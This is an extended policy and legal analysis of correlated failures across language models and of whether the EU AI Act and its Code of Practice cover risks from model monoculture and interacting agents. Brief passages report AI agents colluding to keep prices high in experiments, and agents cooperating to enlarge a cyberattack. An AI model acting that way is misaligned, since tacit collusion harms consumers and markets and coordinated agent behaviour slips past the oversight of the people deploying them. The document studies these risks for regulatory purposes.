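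Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify models that fail more independently. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for how popular each wrong answer was among the other models. They also collected the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. To estimate how much two models' answers had in common, they measured how much better a compression program could shrink them together than separately.

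The pairs of models that differed most on an adjusted version of this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers showed no such difference. A buyer might therefore be able to choose a more independent second model without seeing any developer's training data. But the link is modest, and even the most different pairs were not fully independent on average.

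Shared errors also limit the benefit of asking several models and taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. Including weaker models in the vote may explain some of the shortfall.

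*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues examined programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Outages and shared infrastructure

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok had overlapping outages, and users of Google's Gemini also reported problems. OpenAI opened its incident at 10:43 a.m. New York time and declared it resolved at 12:55 p.m., according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) points out that switching models helps little when several services fail at once.

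Info-Tech Research Group found no broad outage at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Cloudflare that could explain all the events. When Info-Tech wrote its analysis, neither OpenAI nor xAI had published a cause. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported no verified evidence for another possible explanation, that people who couldn't use Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The outages may have had a hidden common cause or coincided by chance.

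Chance becomes a more plausible explanation for simultaneous outages as individual outages become more common. The network-testing company Ookla counted 51 days of high disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. These figures are based on complaints by users in the United States, so they partly reflect how many people use the services. Complaints about Claude, for example, rose from almost none in early 2025 to 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026 as its use grew, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

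In June 2026, a Claude outage caused problems in Anthropic's own apps and developer interface, but customers who reached Claude through Google's or Amazon's cloud were unaffected, according to a company statement quoted by TechRound. Using the same family of models through a different host was enough to avoid this sort of failure, so a model and its host need separate attention.

Public records contain little about the consequences of such outages. OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident database, describes a global outage on 23 June and reports no direct physical harm. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) covers a 19 July outage that reached Europe, but gives little indication of its scale beyond "over 250 complaints". Neither entry lists the hospitals, banks or public services that lost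 access.

Outages are easy to notice, and staff can fall back on a manual procedure. The update that drops decimal commas is more dangerous because the service keeps running and its answers still look normal. It would not be included in a count of outages. The Bank of England's February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concerns that financial firms have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice.

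### How concentrated is the use of models?

Some of the best figures on shared suppliers come from finance, and the most detailed are from outside the EU. In the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three most common suppliers in each category accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers that firms named. A third of AI uses relied on a third party's product, up from 17 percent in 2022.

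The 44 percent is not a market share for general-purpose models, because the survey covered all kinds of AI, and foundation models, which include large language models, made up only 17 percent of uses. The survey also counted suppliers without weighting them by importance, so a model that drafts emails could count as much as one that approves payments. The Bank of England said in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that it would run a new edition of the survey in 2026.

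More recent evidence is less precise. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) from June record that participants in a working group surveyed their professional contacts and found concentration particularly in models and computing power, with few alternatives. The minutes also record a need for a shared understanding of firms' relationships with AI suppliers.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, gave a presentation on 13 workshops with banks (ECB, 2025). Most banks in the sample had developed their own AI for credit decisions and fraud detection, but cloud companies tended to host it. For these uses, a shared host is more likely than a shared model to cause simultaneous failures. This may not be true of generative AI. Banks increasingly use it for coding, document analysis and customer support, according to a February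 2026 speech published by the ECB.

In a June letter, the ECB (2026) warned that AI risks could become systemic if a widely used tool failed at many firms at once. The letter doesn't measure how close Europe is to that danger.

There seem to be no comparable public figures for European hospitals, electricity grids and emergency services. Useful data would have to show which model and version each critical service uses, where it runs and what happens if it stops. No single company is likely to have all of this. The Californian developer in the triage example knows that the Lyon firm is a customer, but may not know which hospitals use the firm's tool. The hospital may not know that the ambulance service depends on the same model.

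### When is a shared model worth the risk?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the danger. Critics often complain that when every employer uses one algorithm, the people it rejects can't find work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan, the latter a co-author of the 2021 theorem on competing firms, reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be left without a job however the firms rank them. One algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination than 90 algorithms whose combined effect is hard to trace.

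Simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this argument. In the first, 20 firms each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When the firms used a random mix of language models, about 20 percent received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, with a fixed number of jobs, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than a random mix did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Among the markets that used language models, the one where every firm used the same model did worst.

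The argument about fixed places doesn't carry over to triage, because there is no fixed number of heart attacks that a hospital can correctly recognise. Hedden and Raghavan accept that people are more likely to be hired under a variety of algorithms if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score. Triage is closer to that case. If the second hospital's tool catches a patient the first one missed, no other patient has to be missed as a result.

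Variety also has a drawback if it forces some hospitals to use worse models. This isn't inevitable, since for many tasks there are several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Hedden and Raghavan suggest an alternative, combining many algorithms into one that everybody uses. In their hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' independent estimates slightly outperformed a market in which each firm used its own. However, they doubt that this would always be practical, and the firms' errors in the simulation were independent, unlike those of real language models. A combined system would also give every user the same point of failure.

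How much accuracy is worth giving up for variety depends on whether failures do more harm when they happen together. Suppose one shared model would fail on 0.5 percent of days, while each of several independent alternatives would fail on 1 percent. If a failure does the same harm whether or not others happen at the same time, the shared model is better, because it halves the expected number of failures. This would be a reasonable assumption for a tool that summarises meeting notes.

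That would be a poor assumption for emergency care, where hospitals take one another's patients when something goes wrong. If harm grew with the square of the number of hospitals failing on the same day, a model shared by all 100 hospitals would have to fail about 50 times less often than independent alternatives to cause the same expected harm. Real alternatives are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If their failures had a correlation of 0.1, the shared model would have to fail only about 8.5 times less often.

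This calculation leaves out an advantage of shared models. Once somebody finds a fault, one fix can reach every user, while ten separate models might need ten investigations. A bad update can spread just as quickly, but the provider can reduce that risk by releasing each update to a few customers first. This lowers the correlation between failures without making anyone switch to a worse model.

It wouldn't help with a blind spot that has been in the model from the start. The best backup for that may be something other than a second language model, such as a nurse following a written protocol. People share biases too, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, but a nurse can still order a heart test that the triage tool didn't suggest.

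## Does the Act's definition of systemic risk cover harm that no single model causes?

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but only as Article 3(65) defines them. If that definition excludes a feedback loop between two companies' agents, or a blind spot that many models share, a provider can ignore that risk without breaching Article 55.

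No court has yet interpreted the definition. The European Commission will base its enforcement on the reading in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The wording of Article 3(65)

In the text published by the European Commission, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

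1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain".

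None of these conditions requires one model to cause the harm by itself. The definition's plural wording ("models" and "their reach") is only weak evidence that it covers joint risks, because laws routinely use the plural to refer to a class of things.

The market condition probably matters least here. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe two readings of it. The narrow reading counts only economic effects. The broad reading, which they prefer, treats the fundamental rights that shape the Union market as part of it, so violations of those rights can count too. The choice could decide whether, for example, large-scale defamation is a systemic risk. But hospitals, electricity and banking are large parts of the economy, so a serious disruption of any of them would affect the market on either reading.

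The value chain is a bigger obstacle. It runs from the developer of a model through the firms that build on it to the organisations that use their products. Hacker and colleagues call the spread of harm along this chain "vertical", in contrast to the "horizontal" spread among users that concerns the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A bad update travels down the chain from the Californian developer to the Lyon firm to the hospital. But the saline shortage developed between two chains, where the hospital's agent dealt with the wholesaler's, and it is undecided whether the phrase covers harm of that kind.

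Recital 110 is broader than the definition. Besides disruptions of critical sectors, the text on the European Commission's website mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use" and the risk that one event sets off a "chain reaction" across a whole city or field of activity. "Chain reaction" fits the hospital that loses its ambulance service and its electricity on the same morning. The phrase about interaction is less helpful than it looks. The example given is a model's ability to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure, which suggests a model acting on machinery rather than on another company's model.

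Recitals are part of a law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital can't create a duty or override an article's wording. Recital 110 can therefore guide how the three conditions are interpreted only where their wording allows it.

### When is a risk "specific" to advanced models?

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues show can mean at least three things.

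It could refer to the category of risk, such as cyberattacks or disinformation. A category would then be systemic only if it arose with the most advanced models and not older ones. This reading would exclude many categories, since older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation to some extent.

A risk could instead be specific to advanced models because of its level. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. On this reading, a risk qualifies if that combination is significantly greater for advanced models than for less advanced ones. Weapons are the standard example. An old model might give a would-be attacker some help with a biological weapon, but the risk still qualifies if a frontier model gives much more.

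On the third and widest reading, the risk only has to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if less advanced models have them too. Writing text is such a capability, so nearly any harm from a language model could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but conclude that the second reading prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capabilities. The third reading fits badly with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power. Those measures make sense for identifying unusual abilities, not ones that every chatbot has. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also treat high-impact capabilities as something more than generic text production.

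The second reading oddly excludes any risk that an advanced model and an old one pose about equally, even if it is very high for both. Hacker and colleagues give the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, and cite one study that measured a rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. If better models make fewer errors, the risk looks specific to worse models. The remaining argument for covering hallucinations is that people are more likely to act on a convincing error from a good model. Hacker and colleagues think this argument supports coverage only narrowly, if at all.

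Triage errors have the same problem. A more capable model presumably misses fewer heart attacks, so the risk from each model alone falls as capability rises.

Hacker and colleagues reach the opposite result on discrimination. They find mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased, but conclude that large-scale discrimination does count as a systemic risk, partly because organisations use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. If wide use can make a risk specific to advanced models, then a shared dependence that causes failures across hundreds of hospitals could also qualify. A strict court might reject this argument, though, because wide use isn't a capability.

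They also object that the standard changes as better models appear. An older model is then no longer at the frontier, although just as many hospitals may depend on it. The compute threshold reduces this problem in practice, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays above the threshold until the Commission raises it.

### The comparison with finance

Since 2010, EU financial law has defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Hacker and colleagues also quote a well-known definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott, who contrast breakdowns of an entire system with breakdowns of "individual parts or components". Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) gives the rest of their sentence, in which correlation among most or all of the parts is the evidence of systemic risk.

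The AI Act's definition of systemic risk starts from a model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research, in which systemic risk comes from how the parts of a system interact and not from the properties of each part. For example, a sound bank can fail because the banks that owe it money have failed. By that standard, the main thing to measure for hospitals would be the correlation between their failures.

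They propose four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services depend on one model or platform | The bad update |
| Multiple models | Models fail in parallel, or in ways connected to one another | The shared blind spot and the saline shortage |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Sexual images that xAI's Grok made of people without their consent, spread on X |
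| Model and institution | Government, finance or law enforcement builds a model into its decisions | Predictive policing that repeats the bias in past records |

Only the first level easily fits a definition based on one model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues list interactions between agents among the risks the Act overlooks. But they test the Act in detail only on discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, so they don't work out how the three conditions would apply to agents from two companies.

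The comparison with finance is a better argument about what the law should be than about what it is, because legislators can give a familiar term a new meaning, and did so here. The comparison is also limited because, as Carey points out, financial crises have left a detailed record, whereas the systemic risks of general-purpose models are still largely speculative.

Carey objects that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what AI will do. A model either has the status or lacks it, depending on how it compares with the most advanced models at the time. The Act leaves much of the term's content to the Code of Practice, which developers helped to shape. Carey also sees a gap in how the Act separates models from systems. The Act places systemic risk in the model, but the harm occurs through systems, and a system outside the high-risk categories may be subject to few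 requirements even if the harm reaches people through it.

That last criticism applies especially to interaction. In the pricing experiments of Bichler and colleagues, whether prices stayed high depended partly on how a business configured its agent. A definition tied to the model's capabilities can account for this configuration only indirectly, as something customers may foreseeably do with the model.

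### Can wide use alone bring a model under the rules?

The compute presumption misses a less capable model that every hospital uses, which leaves designation by the Commission under Article 51(1)(b).

The Act lets the Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The word "or" suggests that impact is enough, but point (a) mentions only high-impact capabilities and gives no level of impact for comparison. Recital 111 fills this gap by comparing the model's impact with that of models above the compute threshold. It also states that a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach". This is the Act's best support for designating a popular model with unremarkable capabilities, but the same sentence begins from the premise that systemic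 risks result from particularly high capabilities.

Annex XIII lists the criteria for the decision, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing power used in training;
- the types of input and output;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can access;
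- its impact on the internal market due to its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption settles only one of the criteria for designation. The Commission still has to make an overall assessment, and Carey notes that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria against one another. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation but needs detailed new reasons.

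Counting business users is also a poor way to find dependence. If three software firms build triage tools on one model and sell them to 2,000 hospitals, the model's developer may have only three registered business users. The Commission could still find that the model has a high impact, but would have to prove it without the presumption.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that the Act allows a model's reach to count towards systemic risk, and that wide use can create risk even if the model isn't at the frontier. It defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, and suggests that reach might become relevant at millions of users. Its main concern is bias that slowly shifts public opinion.

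Their measure would not pick out the hospital model. If each of the 2,000 hospitals had 50 staff using the tool, the model would gain 100,000 users, far short of millions. The patients it sorts wouldn't count, because they don't use the model themselves. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a model in healthcare, finance or infrastructure may pose systemic risk because of where people use it, but they leave that risk out of their study. Their argument that reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe may be true of biased chatbots, but it is less convincing for a model that emergency services depend on.

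The Commission's statements suggest different scopes for systemic risk. On a question-and-answer page, the Commission explains that designation exists to capture models whose impact equals that of the most advanced ones, and gives the number of users as a possible criterion. In its guidelines, however, it describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is narrower than the Act's wording, which ties the risks to models' capabilities rather than to the most advanced models.

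The guidelines also interpret "general-purpose model" narrowly, and only a general-purpose model can have systemic-risk status. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for more than 10^23 operations in training and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. It gives the example of a model that took 10^24 operations to train but falls outside the rules because it only transcribes speech. Chapter V wouldn't apply to that model even if every ambulance dispatcher in Europe used it to transcribe emergency calls.

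In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3, a model that predicts and designs proteins, could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. Its smallest version took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Annex XIII also gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. But ESM3 produces proteins instead of human language, so it probably doesn't count as general-purpose, and in that case the Commission can't designate it, whatever its risks. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The guidelines allow exceptions for unusually general models that fail the rule of thumb, so ESM3 might still count as general-purpose.

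The ESM3 case concerns dangerous capabilities, not reach, so it shows only that the Commission reads the entry requirement narrowly. A less capable language model would usually meet that requirement. The harder problem is that, once such a model is designated, Article 55 would oblige its provider to assess systemic risks, which by definition are specific to high-impact capabilities the model lacks. Hacker and colleagues treat such capabilities as essential to systemic risk, which seems to rule out designation for reach alone. The opposing argument is that the words "or an impact" would then have no purpose, and courts prefer to give every part of a law some effect.

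The Commission probably can designate a widely used language model with ordinary capabilities, but the provider would likely challenge the decision. No court has decided whether impact alone is enough, or what the duties would mean for such a model.

### The arguments for and against a broad reading

The case for covering joint harm starts from the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. Neither can be measured for a model in isolation. The probability that a purchasing agent causes a shortage depends on the agents it deals with, and the severity of a bad update depends on how many hospitals install it. A provider that ignored these conditions would misjudge its own model's risk. Under this reading, each provider only has to describe its model as it will operate, so there is no need for a new kind of risk that belongs to several models at once. The reading fits the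 Act's preamble, which mentions reach, critical sectors and chain reactions.

The argument that the definition excludes such harm rests on the structure of Chapter V, where classification, duties and designation all concern one model at a time. Röttger and colleagues limited their study to single models because they understand the Act to regulate specific models. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a method for identifying high-impact capabilities from a model's benchmark scores, but those scores wouldn't show how two models behave together.

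The legislators mentioned interaction in Article 3(13), which defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system to include misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". They used no such words in Article 3(65), the definition of systemic risk. A provider facing a fine could fairly argue that the Act should state plainly any duty to anticipate competitors' products.

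The two arguments are partly compatible. A provider can assess its model under conditions that include other models without becoming responsible for the combined result. That seems the most natural reading of the current text, but the question is undecided.

### One frontier model in most hospitals

Suppose most European hospitals use one frontier model for triage, bed planning and drug orders, and a faulty update makes it misread numbers in all of them overnight. The model is above the compute threshold, so its provider has the Act's four duties for models with systemic risk. The harm affects public health in many countries and spreads down the value chain. The only part of the definition in doubt is whether the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

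The provider could point out that a spreadsheet can also misread a decimal comma. If the same hospitals had used a weaker model with the same fault, the same patients would have been harmed. The risk would then come from the model's reach, not its advanced capabilities.

That comparison assumes that hospitals would have trusted the weaker model with the same work. They would probably have given it less to do and checked its output more often. They rely on the frontier model because it is capable, and that reliance makes its failures more severe. Under Recital 110, systemic risk increases with both capability and reach, which supports this view.

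The definition therefore probably covers this case. The argument is weaker when the failure has less to do with the model's abilities. An error by an agent that plans a hospital's drug supply is a good candidate for coverage, but an expired security certificate that cuts off access is a poor one, even though it could leave just as many hospitals without the service.

### Agents from two providers destabilise a market

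In the second case, agents trade electricity for thousands of companies. Half of the agents run on one provider's frontier model and half on another's, and their reactions to one another make prices swing until some suppliers fail. Both providers have the four duties, and the market impact is obvious.

This kind of harm isn't specific to advanced AI, since two simple multiplication rules were enough to drive a book's price past $23 million. On the second reading, the question is whether advanced models make such harm significantly more likely or severe. One reasonable argument that they do is that companies give more money and freedom to agents that can plan and use tools. The European Commission has acknowledged that a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether it is designated as posing systemic risk. But the experimental evidence doesn't yet settle this. Lee found strong collusion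 among providers' cheapest models, and Hammond and colleagues expect greater ability to worsen some failures and reduce others.

The definition's value-chain requirement is harder to meet. Each model's tendencies spread down its own value chain to thousands of agents, but the price swings arise when agents from the two chains trade with each other. Each provider could accurately show that its own agents don't cause such swings when they trade with copies of themselves.

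The definition therefore probably covers only some of this harm. If a model has a tendency that a test can detect, such as copying every sudden price move, the risk from that tendency can meet the definition because it comes from the model and spreads with it. Instability that appears only when the model interacts with another particular model is much harder to fit into the definition, which makes neither provider responsible for the pair. If one of the models were below the threshold and had not been designated, only the other's provider would have any duty under Article 55, although both models were needed for the crash.

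### Twenty models below the threshold share one error

Suppose, finally, that hospitals use triage tools built on twenty smaller models, all of which miss heart attacks without chest pain. A field of twenty smaller models is realistic, since Carey cites a December 2024 count of 63 models trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

None of the twenty models automatically has systemic-risk status. Every criterion in Annex XIII describes one model, and none concerns its similarity to others. If each model were available to 9,000 business users, the twenty together would have up to 180,000, yet none would be presumed to have high impact. The Commission would have to make twenty separate decisions, each based on a model that looks unimportant by itself.

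Designation wouldn't solve the specificity problem either. If frontier models make the same error about as often as weaker ones, the risk is no greater for advanced models, and if they make it less often, the risk is greater for weaker models. In both cases, the risk falls outside the definition on the second reading.

The definition almost certainly doesn't cover this case. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that without systemic-risk status, a model's provider also has no duty to monitor the model after release or to report serious incidents. The paper also describes how developers increasingly build models on one another's outputs, which suggests a possible exception. If all twenty models had learned the error from a single frontier model's answers, that model's provider might have to treat the error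 as a risk spreading from its own product. No court has decided whether the Act's term "value chain" includes models trained in this way.

The result could be different if the twenty models were all at the frontier. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the risk of models failing together may rise even as each one improves. For example, if two weaker tools each miss 4 percent of heart attacks, independently of each other, both will miss the same heart attack in 0.16 percent of cases. If two better tools each miss only 1 percent, but half of those misses coincide, both will miss the same one in 0.5 percent of cases, about three times as often.

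An error that frontier models share is therefore arguably specific to advanced capabilities, though some of the measured similarity may arise only because the questions are hard. If it is, each provider would have the four duties for its own model, but testing that model alone would show only an improvement on the previous version.

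## What must a provider do about other companies' models and about its own model's reach?

*Article 55*(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the Act defines them, "at Union level, including their sources", if they may stem from the development, marketing or use of models with systemic risk. How far a provider must consider other companies' models and its own model's popularity depends largely on the meaning of "stem from" and "use".

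Saying that a harm stems from a model could mean that the model is its origin or, more loosely, that the model is one of several causes. The harm from the bad update that drops decimal commas fits both readings. The saline shortage fits only the looser one, because it took both the hospital's agent and the wholesaler's to cause it. Each provider would therefore have to consider the shortage only under the looser reading.

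The Act's preamble gives some support to the looser reading. Under the recital on this duty, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider should report an incident that the development or use of its model "causes", while Article 55(1)(b) uses the weaker phrase "may stem from". The difference is at most suggestive, since legislators don't always choose their verbs carefully.

For its signatories, the Code of Practice defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors". This breadth matters because dependence on a model arises after its release. If the word meant only the provider's own use, the Californian developer could ignore what hospitals do with the triage tool.

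CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act "relatively vague" on how to carry out the duty. The Code is more detailed. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code's version also informs how the Commission assesses the alternative methods of companies that haven't signed it.

### Which risks go on the list

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that applies to the most advanced models, begins with a list of systemic risks that the provider has to draw up. Four specified risks are always on the list:

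- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

Neither interaction between companies' models nor monoculture is one of the four specified risks, but interaction can contribute to one. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, for example, cooperation between agents made a cyberattack larger, so a provider assessing cyber risk has good reason to ask whether its agents would cooperate. A shortage or a wave of missed heart attacks doesn't fall under any of the four, so such a harm is on the provider's list only if the provider adds it.

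Measure 2.1 sets out how a provider identifies systemic risks from its model. The provider first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, under five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents and "risks to critical sectors or infrastructure". It then analyses the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic risks stemming from the model.

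Two of the characteristics in Appendix 1.2.2 describe the bad update well. A risk can be "reach-dependent", which means it grows with the model's reach, or "compounding or cascading", which means it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions. But the Code treats these only as contributing characteristics. A risk must still have the three essential ones, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). A provider can therefore drop a risk it decides isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, even if many hospitals depend on the model.

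In a statement released with the final text, the independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement isn't part of the Code, but a provider that wanted a short list of risks could cite it.

Appendix 1.3 lists more possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's tendencies to collude with other AI systems, miscoordinate with them and come into conflict with them. "Interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" is a separate entry, as is the number of business users and end-users, including people who use a product that contains the model. That count would include the staff of a Lille hospital who use the Lyon firm's triage tool, even though the Lyon firm is the developer's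 only registered customer.

The Code's glossary defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors". This is strong evidence that signatories can't assess a model as if it were the only one on the market. But identifying a source doesn't establish that there is a systemic risk. A provider may find that its petrol-pricing agents tend to keep prices high, conclude that expensive petrol isn't a systemic risk, and go no further.

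The Code adds up risks within a company. Its definition of a model covers all the versions that together create a systemic risk, including the widely used ones, and a provider may describe several of its models in one report if their assessments can't be understood separately. The Code has no equivalent rule for models from different companies. If twenty providers each had a frontier model with the same blind spot, each would add up only the effects of its own versions.

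Rivals' models matter mainly as a source of information. When a provider compiles its list, it must consider relevant information about "similar models", which can include other companies' models that appear to have much the same abilities and tendencies. Suppose a rival's triage model misses heart attacks without chest pain and a patient dies. If the Californian developer has reason to think the two models are similar, it should ask whether its own has the same fault. This could expose some shared faults, but only after somebody has noticed the first failure and the second company has heard about it.

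Measure 2.1 also obliges signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel. If the AI Office sent every signatory a list of known failures between agents, each would have to consider it, without any amendment to the Code. Under the Code's precautionary principle, signatories also recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks. If one hospital in ten uses a model, its provider may need to assess the risks of most hospitals soon using it.

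### What the provider has to test

Once a risk is on the list, the provider must write scenarios for it, gather information about it, test the model, work out how the risk could lead to harm, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It must also monitor the model after release. None of these duties applies to a risk the provider has dropped, so identification is the most important step for interaction and monoculture risks.

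The Code requires providers to gather information that isn't tied to a specific model, and suggests market analyses, incident databases and expert interviews as sources. A market analysis could show that most triage products contain the same model. But the Code's example of such an analysis covers the capabilities of other models on the market, not how many critical services use each one, and providers choose methods that suit the risk.

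Appendix 3.2 requires a provider's tests to "match the expected use context" of its model. That includes using equivalent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. The provider must consider integrations planned for its own model and those it knows others already use with similar models. A provider that knows hospitals run ordering agents on a rival's model may therefore have to test its own model as an ordering agent.

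It's less clear whether the use context includes the agents on the other side of the transaction. The Code's examples are scaffolding and tool access, which a provider could test with an ordering agent and a passive list of prices. But an ordering agent normally deals with wholesalers, and more and more of them may have agents too. The Code's recitals call for interpretation in light of its purpose, which favours including the other side's agents.

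Signatories also can't defend a weak test by showing that competitors do no better. The Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. METR (2025) reads the commitment on safety frameworks the same way. Its notes on a sample framework describe best practice as something developers must meet and exceed.

It is debatable whether the state of the art includes tests with several companies' agents. Lee's experiment with four providers' models shows that such tests are feasible for pricing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles for testing and deploying agents. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) concludes that current risk management frameworks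 aren't equipped for risks between different actors' agents. A provider could fairly argue that no accepted method exists yet for hospitals or power grids. It would be harder to argue, at least after identifying the risk, that running no such tests puts it at the forefront of research.

The rules on estimates are even looser. A provider may express the risk as a probability distribution, but it may also write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", one of the Code's examples. For triage, it could do that without working out how often the tools in different hospitals fail together, so the estimate could miss the correlation between failures that made such a difference in the calculation with a hundred hospitals.

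Monitoring after release could supply some of the missing data. If a provider also sells products that contain its model, it must monitor the model in those products. Google (2026) reports that it studies logs from its consumer products to find new patterns of adoption. For other companies' products, the Code offers a choice of methods, such as user feedback, talks with affected groups and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

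None of these methods gives the provider a full view. The Californian developer can count the Lyon firm's requests but may not know whether a nurse checked the answers. If customers run the model on their own computers, the developer may not see the requests at all. It also has no access to a rival's logs.

At a July meeting with the Code's signatories, the AI Office explained how analysing real-world use can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Better analysis by each provider would help it assess its own model's reach more than interactions with other companies' models, because its records can show growing dependence on its model but only one side of an exchange between two companies' agents.

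### Which risks are acceptable, and who decides?

A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. To do this, it must normally sort each risk into measurable tiers defined by the model's capabilities. It can add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. Capability tiers work reasonably well for weapons, where the main question is what the model could help somebody do.

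Tiers based on capabilities alone work badly for dependence. If the share of hospitals using a model rose from 5 to 60 percent, its tier wouldn't change, because its capabilities would be the same. For any risk other than the four specified ones, the Code allows a provider to use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The provider could decide, for example, that the risk is unacceptable if an outage would leave more than a tenth of emergency departments without a working way to rank patients.

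The provider chooses that number and writes the justification for it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance, and that providers don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. GovAI found a similar problem with biological risk, where providers have considerable discretion and use methods that are hard to compare. Biological risk is one of the four specified risks. The Code gives far less direction on interaction or dependence, so assessments of those are likely to vary even more.

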